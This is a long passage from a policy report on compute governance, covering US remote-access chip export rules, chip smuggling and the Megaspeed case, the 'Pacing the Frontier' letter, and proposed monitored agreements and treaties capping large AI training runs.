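A Chinese company renting just under the limit therefore could not train a model near the frontier in a useful time, though it could repeat DeepSeek's 2024 training run. The limit is far below the thresholds in the reporting laws. Biden's executive order, for example, required owners to report clusters about 130 times as large. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the limit is also less than half of what the Diffusion Rule would have let a buyer order without a licence. Because it restricts computing speed, it also applies to customers who only run finished models.

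Operators cannot avoid the rule by spreading a customer's work over several buildings. Data centres count together if they are "linked", meaning they share resources and workloads as a single whole. A Chinese developer might still rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators. Those chips would help with experiments, but joining the sites for one large run would probably make them linked.

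#### Checking the customers

The rule makes suppliers responsible for finding out who the data centre's customers are. They must obtain information about the centre's own checks on its customers, including whether companies in the restricted countries own or control any of them. If the centre cannot or will not answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. According to Holland & Knight, the duty also covers a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one.

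The rule can also apply to chips already in place. If a data centre that served local firms starts renting more than the threshold to a Chinese firm, BIS treats the change as a new transfer, and the operator needs a licence. Data centres that already had such customers must get a licence within 90 days to keep serving them or "face future export restrictions". BIS guidance of 1 December gave the deadline as 17 February 2027, according to Lin in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*.

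BIS will consider applications case by case. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, reports in *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* that BIS expects about a hundred more applications a year and has listed no criteria for deciding them. The effect could therefore range from a near-ban to a paperwork requirement, depending on how officials use their discretion.

The main exemption is for "commercial recommender systems", which online shops and social media companies use to rank products or posts. The system must have no other function, so one that generates new content does not qualify. Using the exemption also requires filing a report with BIS. The same chips can run both kinds of system, so the exemption relies on the data centre operator knowing which kind its tenant is running.

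A bigger gap is that the rule covers data centres abroad, including those of American companies, but not data centres in the United States. As ChinaTalk puts it, a Chinese firm renting in Virginia is outside the rule for now. The customer checks that BIS proposed in 2024 would have applied there.

#### Five countries and the chip factories

A separate part of the rule requires a licence for any advanced chip sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever its use. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in all five. Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation told the Hindustan Times that the four Asian countries had been hubs for moving chips on to China or renting them to Chinese laboratories. Brazil's inclusion surprised him more, though he pointed to the country's looser rules on disclosing who runs a business.

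Buyers with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the supplier reports each month. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists what the reports must contain: the parties and their parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. BIS will be able to use the reports to build a partial register of where American companies' chips are in these five countries. However, the reports describe deliveries, and a chip can move afterwards. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require checks on where the chips actually are.

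The rule also covers chip factories and packaging firms. They could previously clear some advanced chips without a licence by certifying that the design fell below the control limits. BIS has removed or narrowed those routes for designers in China and other listed countries. This makes it harder for a Chinese company to have its own AI chip made abroad.

#### Does BIS have the authority?

BIS now says that part of this was already illegal under the 2023 rule. It reads the rule's phrase "for an entity" as covering chips in a third country if a Chinese company was the main remote user, taking more than half of the computing power. It advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Many operators had understood the opposite from BIS's guidance, and Morrison Foerster calls the agency's account of past arrangements contestable. Nvidia told data-centre operators in November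 to get at least 51% of their business from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole*.

The new controls may also face a challenge. WilmerHale doubts whether the law gives BIS power over a foreign company's sale of computing time, as opposed to the export of a chip. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to add that power, but Congress has not passed it. Fedasiuk says that the Commerce Department considered controlling computing services in the mid-2000s, but that its lawyers concluded it had no authority to.

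The Commerce Department may also lack enthusiasm for enforcing a rule that others wrote. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a press release from Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule. WilmerHale reads this as a sign of a split within the government.

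### What partner governments have agreed to

The United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026, going by the date on BIS's press release. All ten belong to Pax Silica, a group Washington launched in December 2025 to secure technology supply chains. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) lists the partners as Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom.

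Business Today's *Nvidia chip row effect?* reports that the signatories promise stronger safeguards against the theft or illicit transfer of sensitive AI technology where it could give a military or intelligence advantage. They also intend to set up working groups. The State Department's summary, reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), lists five proposed groups, on subjects such as supply-chain cooperation and AI security. The summary does not mention quotas, inspections or limits on training runs. For now, the signatories have stated a common purpose, and each country still runs its own controls.

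Taiwan and the Netherlands did not sign, although TSMC and ASML hold two of the most concentrated steps in the supply chain. Singapore signed but appeared on BIS's list of high-risk destinations at almost the same time, so partnership evidently doesn't guarantee easier access to chips. China's foreign ministry responded that it opposed "closed, exclusive groupings" in AI.

Malaysia's planned disclosure rule could matter more for monitoring. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reported. Officials could check the two figures against each other. An H100, with its share of the server and cooling, draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so a busy site with 10,000 of them should use about 14 megawatts. If it used three megawatts, officials would have good reason to ask where the other chips were. The disclosures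 would not reveal who rents the chips or what they train, but the Malaysian government would collect the data itself and so depend less on American suppliers' reports.

### Smuggling and the Megaspeed affair

Some chips reach China illegally. In December 2025 the US Justice Department said it had broken up a network accused of exporting or trying to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, partly by relabelling them with the name of an invented company. The announcement came on the same day as Trump's decision to allow H200 sales to China. Prosecutors in Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025 over the supply of servers that may have contained Nvidia chips.

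Trade statistics suggest that such cases are a small part of the traffic. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* concludes that the pattern is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. The evidence is indirect, since customs records of the same trade often disagree for innocent reasons, but a sixfold difference is hard to explain that way.

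The best-known suspect is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore and a large Nvidia customer, whose case shows how slowly enforcement can move. According to the official timeline in MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, the Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and inspected the company's premises with Singaporean officials in June 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that month. BIS added the company to the Entity List, the American trade blacklist, on 23 November 2026, seventeen months after the inspection.

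By then, news organisations had reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had an affair with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspect of spying for China. China calls the accusation groundless, and the US attorney general said investigators had not reached a conclusion. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November and returned on the day the US blacklisted Megaspeed. Megaspeed says it complies with US export controls.

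Nobody has publicly proved that Megaspeed diverted chips. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that Commerce cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any had occurred. There is better evidence that Commerce delayed. Before it listed Megaspeed and six related firms, it had added nobody to the Entity List since October 2025. Business Today reports that Trump had ordered a crackdown on suspected smugglers three times, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly opposed it.

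### How much computing power China rents

Smuggled and rented chips are both hard to count. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up every known source of chips in April 2026 and estimated the total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. A second estimate, based on what Chinese models need, was nearly the same. Even so, ChinaTalk was confident only that the figure was right to within a factor of ten, mainly because of smuggling and remote access. It argued that the government should require customer checks, if only to find out how well its controls were working.

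Later estimates of the rented share are similar. The Institute for Progress put China's total computing power at 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026, about one million of them rented abroad, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. The institute expected the rented part to reach 2.8 million, or about a third of the total, by the end of 2027. ChinaTalk's November estimate is a fifth, down from more than a third in April because ChinaTalk changed its model.

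The share is higher for training large models, because rented chips tend to sit in bigger clusters than Chinese-made ones. According to ChinaTalk, rented chips provide a third of the computing power that China can use for its most advanced models, or roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Individual cases are consistent with this. Fedasiuk cites a White House statement that the Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on GB300 servers in Thailand. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, found signs that six leading models from four Chinese laboratories used Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, which the laboratories could only have rented or smuggled.

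Early reports suggest the new rule is having an effect. Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.5, missed its expected November release, and one source told Reuters that the restrictions could delay it into 2027. According to a person familiar with Moonshot, losing all overseas computing would lengthen the time between its major releases from about six months to more than a year. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, published by Tom's Hardware, cites a Bloomberg report of unused rental capacity in Asia. The evidence covers only a few weeks and comes largely from unnamed sources. American companies were also blocking Chinese developers from training on their models' outputs at the time, which could explain some of the delay.

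Chinese laboratories are looking for chips that the US government cannot cut off. DeepSeek plans to train its V5 model, due in 2027, mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and thinks that figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory.

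## Monitored agreements that let development continue

The United States did not need China's consent to impose its chip controls, but the controls provide little information about what Chinese developers train on the chips they have. Some researchers and AI company staff want an agreement under which rival states would declare their largest training runs to each other, let each other verify the declarations, and prepare a way to slow down together if they ever had to. Developers could keep training until then. By contrast, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt dangerous AI development and restrict the scale of training.

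### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Its one request is that the US government support international work on the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signers say their employers believe they could be close to automating AI research. Progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

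The letter does not ask anyone to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said they wanted the option of a pause, with a third party's support, but not a pause itself (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The letter never mentions chips or training compute, but it is relevant to compute governance because checking how others use their chips is one of the main tools that a joint slowdown would need.

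*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list that a GitHub user saved on the first day, has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The software developer Simon Willison later gave the total as 1,324. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta; and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. A little under half of the early signatures came from Anthropic. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), reproduces a count based on LinkedIn staff numbers, in which about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. Mowshowitz found SpaceX, which owns xAI, conspicuously absent.

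OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism in June. The endorsements don't commit either company to doing anything before the tools exist. A company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, so it has a commercial reason to prefer a check that would bind all of them.

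The many signers differ widely on whether AI development should slow or stop. Dean Ball of OpenAI said he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but that it would be negligent to have no plan for one. He thought the United States and China would be enough to start with. His colleague Micah Carroll wrote that the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Another OpenAI signer opposed stopping altogether. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* also reports disagreement in the published comments.

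Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, thought the letter played down the danger. He doubted that the security measures and stronger oversight it proposed could contain machines that improve themselves. Mowshowitz defended the vague wording as necessary to get so many signatures. Opponents of a slowdown worry about the harm it could do. Axios reported that a third of American wealth was in shares tied to AI, and that companies and officials feared handing the lead to China.

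The US government had delayed some models before the letter appeared. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Nolan describes these decisions as having few rules and little transparency. Officials can handle single American releases this way, but a foreign government could hardly match a slowdown without knowing its terms.

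### A pact among the laboratories

On 3 September 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called on all frontier laboratories to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. The laboratories would negotiate it among themselves, and third parties would have to be able to verify it. The five signers were state legislators who had led the work on their states' frontier AI laws: Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes of New York, Daniel Didech and Mary Edly-Allen of Illinois, and Scott Wiener of California. They did not see the framework as a substitute for legislation, but they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

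The idea predates the letter. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes that developers pause together when tests find dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom agreed that laboratories should pause if they detected such capabilities.

The legislators' statement does not specify a pace, a way to measure it or a penalty for leaving. Competition law is another obstacle, because rivals that agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, who signed the July letter, raised this problem. A voluntary pact would also give American laboratories no way to restrain a Chinese competitor that stayed out.

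### Slowing down only past a threshold

The Institute for Progress examined the letter's case in a later report and found "pacing" too vague a term to guide policy. It proposes a conditional version, in which experts would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff to safer work, such as spreading existing AI more widely or researching how to make models safer and society more resilient.

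Suppose a company has 100,000 H100s running AI agents that design and test new training methods, and it crosses a threshold. It could keep all the chips running but move them to other work, perhaps 60,000 to serving customers and 40,000 to research on controlling its models. The company would still earn money, and the institute thinks AI capabilities might still improve much faster than they do today.

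The report gives examples of thresholds but no figures. One is a rate of improvement in models' reasoning. Another is an AI system developing an efficient attack on a widely used encryption method such as RSA. A biological threshold might be someone using an AI system to design and make an effective weapon cheaply with equipment anyone can buy. For misbehaving models, the report suggests basing thresholds on a company's internal tests or the harm that incidents cause.

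The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would write guidelines with advice from AI companies, chipmakers and outside evaluators. The guidelines would cover human oversight, the division of resources between safety and capability research, and ways to keep companies viable during a shift in resources. But the institute does not ask anyone to commit to them, and crossing a threshold would only "trigger consideration" of moving resources. It suggests subsidised computing for safety teams, but no penalty for companies that make no changes.

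Checking compliance would be harder than under a simple limit on training runs. Research consists of many experiments, most far smaller than a frontier run, so a monitor would need to know what a whole cluster was doing. It would also have to distinguish safety research from research that makes models more capable, although both use the same chips and often the same methods. The institute itself says that a rule allowing reinforcement learning only for safety purposes "may be impossible to verify in principle".

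It warns that without better technology, a reliable international agreement would probably need large-scale inspections or data-centre shutdowns, and "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing. It therefore calls for a public-private consortium to develop verification equipment. It also recommends that American officials use their dialogue with China to work on common guidelines and discuss which checks each side might accept.

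### Who would do the monitoring

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) orders the monitoring options by how intrusive they are. The least intrusive is for countries to report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. A more intrusive option is for an international body to check whether each country has adopted and enforced suitable rules. The most intrusive is for international inspectors to look for large data centres and enter them, somewhat as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites.

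Belfield favours the IAEA model in the long run. He proposes four institutions, each of which would grow in phases out of something that already exists.

| Institution | Model | Phases |
|---|---|---|
| National regulation of frontier AI | Nuclear plant licensing, among others | Risk assessments before training; stronger security; usage reports and data-centre audits; approval before release |
| International AI Agency | The IAEA | Tests of new models; a network of safety institutes; shared standards; monitoring of compliance; trial inspections |
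| Secure Chips Agreement | The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Chip registry; chain of custody and random audits; security features on chips; no advanced chips for states outside the agency |
| US-led allied AI project | The F-35 fighter programme | Agreement on a pilot; one frontier training run; larger investment; absorption of other projects; agreements with adversaries |

Under this plan, national regulators would oversee companies, and the agency would check the regulators and the largest data centres. The chip agreement would give countries a reason to cooperate, since only those that complied could import advanced chips. Belfield thinks this would work because chips go out of date quickly, so no country could rely on a stockpile for long. The agency would also help members share in the benefits of AI, much as the IAEA promotes nuclear energy.

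When the UN Secretary-General and others suggested an "IAEA for AI" in 2023, critics objected that states did not agree on the danger of AI as they had on that of nuclear weapons. Belfield expects tests of new models to supply the evidence for an agreement. Other critics said software is too intangible to inspect. Belfield agrees about finished models but thinks training can be inspected because it needs expensive equipment and a great deal of power. His argument supports monitoring training runs, but inspectors could do little about a model that someone had already copied.

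Time is a harder problem for the plan. Belfield expects the institutions to take years or decades to develop, and points out that the IAEA, founded in 1957, didn't settle its model inspection agreement until the early 1970s. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI research could be fully automated by 2028. If they are even roughly right, an agency that developed as slowly as the IAEA would be too late for the period the July letter is about.

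Belfield also expects China to stay outside, citing the general rivalry, Chinese anger at the chip controls and American fears of espionage. An agency of American allies might keep its members from undercutting one another on safety, but it could not show the United States what Chinese laboratories were training. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) instead proposes starting with a treaty among the United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips. Chip owners would report their computing to a new international agency, and later the hardware would report it directly. Members would restrict exports of advanced chips to non-members.

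#### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that national governments inspect companies, and that an International AI Organization certify countries whose laws and enforcement meet common standards. Existing bodies monitor countries' rules on aviation, shipping and money laundering in a similar way. Certified countries could refuse to import goods that uncertified countries made with AI, and stop exporting AI chips to those countries.

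A government might have to adopt these trade bans to be certified, so each new member would add to the pressure on countries outside. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary by Trager, Kreps and Harack, suggests that a few major powers could start the organisation before there was wide consensus.

Certification would expose fewer secrets than data-centre inspections, because the international staff would mostly deal with regulators. But it would require countries to trust one another's governments. If Chinese regulators certified that a laboratory had made no secret training runs, American officials would have little reason to believe them, and Chinese officials would have similar doubts about American regulators. The plan also leaves out AI that states build for military or intelligence purposes, so a country could use that exemption to hide a large run.

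### One declared run, from notice to penalty

A working agreement would still have a lot to settle, as an example shows. In *Proving the Negative*, a War on the Rocks article, Daley (2026) outlines a deal under which the United States and China would declare in advance every training run above a certain amount of compute. Undeclared runs above that amount would be illegal, but declared ones could be of any size. Daley does not give a threshold, so suppose it is 10^26 FLOP, as in the American laws, and an American company wants to train a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. On the usual conversion, that takes about 58,000 H100s for 100 days.

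The company declares the run under American law, and the government forwards the notice to a technical secretariat that the two countries govern jointly. It is unclear which official would handle the notice. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that neither government has put one institution clearly in charge of evaluating frontier AI. The agreement would also need to specify how early the notice must arrive, what it must contain and whether later fine-tuning counts towards the total.

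To check the notice, the secretariat needs a registry of who owns which chips. Belfield thinks reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to start one. None of these firms could account for Huawei's chips, so China would have to provide its own list and the United States would need a way to test it. China would also have to choose between admitting to smuggling by listing smuggled chips and undermining the registry from the start by leaving them out.

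During training, the company and the data-centre operator keep tamper-evident records, and the secretariat receives a narrow extract. Whether such records can be reliable without revealing secrets is a separate technical question. Even accurate records could lead to a dispute. If engineers raised the chips' utilisation from 40% to 50%, the run would reach 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP in the same 100 days, a quarter more than the company declared. Daley's outline does not specify whether that would be a breach or only a reason to correct the notice.

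The secretariat then compares the records with the registry. Suppose the registry lists 80,000 H100s at the site, the declared run uses 58,000, and the company's other records account for 10,000. The 12,000 left unexplained could be broken or in storage. But if they were running at 40% of peak, they could perform about 4 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, which is well below the threshold, and complete a secret run of 10^26 FLOP in eight months. The two governments would have to decide beforehand how large a gap justifies action and how long the company has to explain it.

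In most cases the figures would presumably match and the run would go ahead. China and the United States would each get some warning that the other had a more powerful model coming. Daley argues that this is weaker than a cap but would still make surprises less damaging. His outline contains no procedure for slowing down, so parties that wanted that option would need to add triggers like those the Institute for Progress suggests.

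If the gap remains unexplained, the secretariat asks for managed access, a visit with limits on what the inspectors may see. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests that automatically detected signs of a breach could trigger such inspections. The agreement would have to say how many visits each side may demand and whether the host may refuse. In 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a proposed ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests. Delay would matter too, because if the secretariat compared records once a month and a visit took another month to arrange, inspectors would arrive around day 60 of a 100-day run.

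Someone must then decide whether the company, or the US government, broke the agreement. Daley lets the parties define a significant breach and does not say who would decide whether one had occurred. If the secretariat needed both countries' consent, each could block a finding against itself. The nuclear system does not solve this problem, because the IAEA's board refers violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China both have a veto.

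Penalties are the least developed part of these agreements. Daley says only that the parties would agree on consequences in advance. The other proposals contain penalties that negotiators could arrange in order of severity, but those penalties are meant for regulating companies or pressuring countries outside an alliance.

| Penalty | Proposed by | Difficulty between the United States and China |
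|---|---|---|
| Halt the training run | Belfield | Only the host government could enforce it |
| Sanction the laboratory and the data centre | Belfield | Each government would have to punish its own companies |
| Withhold advanced chips until the country complies | Belfield | The United States already restricts chip sales to China, and China has no similar hold over American supply |
| Ban imports of goods made with AI | Trager and colleagues | As AI spreads, the ban could cover much of the trade between the two countries, at great cost to both |

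In this example, China would be the injured party, and it could not punish the United States by withholding Nvidia chips. It could stop declaring its own runs, but the United States would probably do the same, and both would lose the warning the agreement was supposed to give them.

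## Treaties that would cap or ban the largest training runs

Under a monitored agreement, the United States and China would know about each other's large training runs, but each could still go ahead with its own. Some researchers think this is far too little, because they expect developers to build a superintelligent system, one much better than humans at all cognitive tasks, before anyone knows how to make it safe. They think a licence would offer little protection, since a regulator would know no better than the developer how to control such a system. They conclude that governments have to limit training before a dangerous model exists.

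The most detailed treaty of this kind is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They point out that developers shape a model's goals through training rather than programming them, and that nobody can yet reliably check or set those goals. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI came to outperform humans at every task. The researchers consider a 10% risk reason enough to stop.

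They would not wait for clearer signs of danger, which might come only after someone had trained a dangerous model. Limiting training would then no longer be enough, because governments would also have to control everyone who ran the model. If the model could do AI research, it might find training methods that need less compute, which would weaken any limit on hardware.

That point may be close. The draft assumes that the models of August 2025 could not do much to advance AI on their own. Scher (2026), who co-wrote the draft, expects in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that AI systems will be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect.

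Some AI companies hope that such systems could also solve the safety problem, so that a short pause would be enough. The drafters doubt this, because an early system might be too weak for the task and one strong enough might not be trustworthy. They want a halt that could last for decades.

### The limits in the MIRI draft

Countries that joined the treaty would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of what DeepSeek-V3 took. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval in advance, and smaller runs would face no requirements. The drafters deliberately set the cap below the frontier, partly because they expect training methods to improve before any treaty takes effect. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), about 30 models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025.

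People could go on using models from before the treaty. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP covers post-training, the further training that developers give a finished model. Without it, a company could keep improving an old model. Many of these models are public, so governments could not stop people from running them, but governments could forbid large modifications.

For a run in the middle band, the developer would submit all its code and data, plus an estimate of the compute. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list. The treaty's technical body could halt the run if the model began to look dangerous, and could also grant exemptions, even above the cap, for work such as medical technology or self-driving cars.

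Suppose a university laboratory wants to train a language model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. That takes 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP, or 19 days on 64 H100s. Under the draft, the laboratory would probably have to move its chips to a monitored data centre and use them remotely. It would then hand over its code and data and wait for both sets of inspectors. It could not use a training method it had invented until the technical body added that method to the list.

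### Why the line is at 16 chips

The laboratory would have to move its chips because the draft requires countries to register and monitor every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. The limit follows from the cap on training. At 40% of their peak speed, 16 H100s perform about 6.3 × 10^15 FLOP per second:

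10^24 ÷ (6.3 × 10^15) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, or five years

The drafters assume faster 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, which shortens the time, but a legal, unmonitored cluster would still need two years to break the cap. It would take one to three weeks to reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring starts, so a hobbyist is unlikely to do so by accident.

The cluster rule constrains post-training less tightly. Under the same two sets of assumptions, 16 H100s would reach the post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP in ten weeks to six months, so the rule alone would not stop a determined group from making a forbidden modification to an old model.

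Large data centres could stay where they are, in private hands, with inspectors on site. Owners of small clusters would usually have to move their chips. The technical body would track new chips from the factory onwards, and chip production would stop wherever this tracking was not possible. If inspectors could not tell what a site's chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

The treaty text gives countries 120 days to find and register every covered cluster. An appendix gives a slower timeline, in which governments are expected to find clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, with two years allowed for the rest. This timeline doesn't settle whether governments could find chips that someone had deliberately hidden.

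### Who would decide and enforce

The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which could later admit other countries and would decide by consensus. The head of the technical body could change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

Any member could ask for a surprise inspection of a suspected site. The host would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, but only after the council had agreed to the visit, so China and the United States could each veto an inspection on its own soil. To make up for this, each country would gather its own intelligence, and any member with credible evidence of a violation could act without waiting for the council.

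Such action would normally begin with sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, a member could sabotage a data centre through a cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb it. The other members would promise not to retaliate. The drafters cite precedents including the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme and the Israeli and American air strikes of June 2025.

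Any use of force would have to be necessary and proportionate, but the draft presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. A company that trained a harmless translation model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP without permission would be presumed to be doing so. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, contains the same clause.

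Countries outside the treaty could not normally buy AI chips or the machines that make them, though they could still rent monitored chips in member states. The drafters see access to chips as a reason to join. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. After leaving, it could still be attacked if it worked on superintelligence. The drafters acknowledge that North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its weapons programme despite sanctions. They mention a stronger safeguard, in which the United States and China would install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters, but they leave it out of the treaty text.

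They also say that neither government is worried enough to sign such a treaty today, and sketch a path towards one. The two countries would start with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Later they would exchange confidential annual reports on their most important systems and announce large training runs in advance, much as in the monitored agreements. They would then negotiate limits and test ways to verify them. A government could therefore support declaring training runs either as a permanent arrangement or as a step towards a ban.

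### Caps up to a thousand times higher

The idea of a treaty cap is older than the MIRI draft. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed banning AI systems that take more than an agreed amount of compute. *A Narrow Path* (2025), by Miotti and colleagues, later put the limit at 10^27 FLOP. *Keep the Future Human*, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, gives the same figure. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), gives 10^25 FLOP as an example of a starting ceiling. The table is based on a comparison by Koopmanschap and Barten and adds the usual conversion to H100s.

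| Proposal | Ban on training above (FLOP) | H100s needed to reach it in 100 days | Monitoring, reporting or licensing from (FLOP) | Limits on speed (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10^24 | 290 | 10^22 | Monitoring above 1.6 × 10^16 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | 2,900 | None given | None given |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | 290,000 | 10^25 | Licence from 10^17, ban above 10^19 |
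| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 | 290,000 | 10^25 | Reporting from 10^18, ban above 10^20 |

The speed limits in the last row apply to running a finished model rather than to training one.

The caps differ so much mainly because they serve different purposes. The MIRI drafters want to stop general-purpose AI from becoming more capable at all, so they chose a level they considered safe and left a margin for better training methods. Aguirre intends his cap only as a final barrier against runaway superintelligence. He concedes that a compute limit would have to be quite low to prevent less extreme systems that could still do great damage. For those he relies on licensing and on strict liability, under which developers would pay for harm even if they were not careless.

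*A Narrow Path* also proposes a licensing system below its cap. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether that system could work, because it would need national regulators with enough independence from politicians. The critique uses cases from Chinese governance to show how that independence could fail.

A high cap is also much easier to police. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that current methods can find most data centres with at least 10,000 H100s if nobody is hiding them. A site of that size running at 40% of peak would take eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP but three days to reach 10^24. The MIRI draft therefore depends on finding far smaller sites.

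The drawback of an easier cap is that it allows much more powerful models. Aguirre set his cap above the compute used to train any model that existed when he wrote. The largest runs of late 2026 have probably passed that cap, so his proposal would now also require some developers to scale back.

### Restricting research as well as training

A fixed cap would not by itself hold AI at its present level, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. The MIRI drafters use an estimate that the compute needed falls threefold each year. At that rate, a legal run of 10^24 FLOP could after five years produce a model as capable as one that needs 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP today, which is more than GPT-4.5 used. To keep covering the same capabilities, governments would have to lower the 16-chip limit to less than one chip within three years.

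Al Ramiah and colleagues would lower the cap whenever a model matched earlier performance with less compute. Governments would then have to look for ever smaller clusters. The MIRI drafters would instead restrict the research behind such gains. They add that progress can come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold.

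The draft would restrict work on more efficient training methods for general-purpose AI, on better AI chips and on ways to spread training across many small sites. Some of this work could continue under supervision, but members could not fund, teach or publish the rest. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal. The drafters' main precedent is the American rule that information about nuclear weapons design is secret from the moment anyone produces it. They note that US courts have never settled whether that rule is constitutional.

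#### Checking that the research has stopped

A secret research project needs much less equipment than a frontier training run. Scher cites a study that found developers had used the computing power of fewer than eight H100s for about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. A secret group could repeat such work with half the number of chips that the draft would leave unmonitored.

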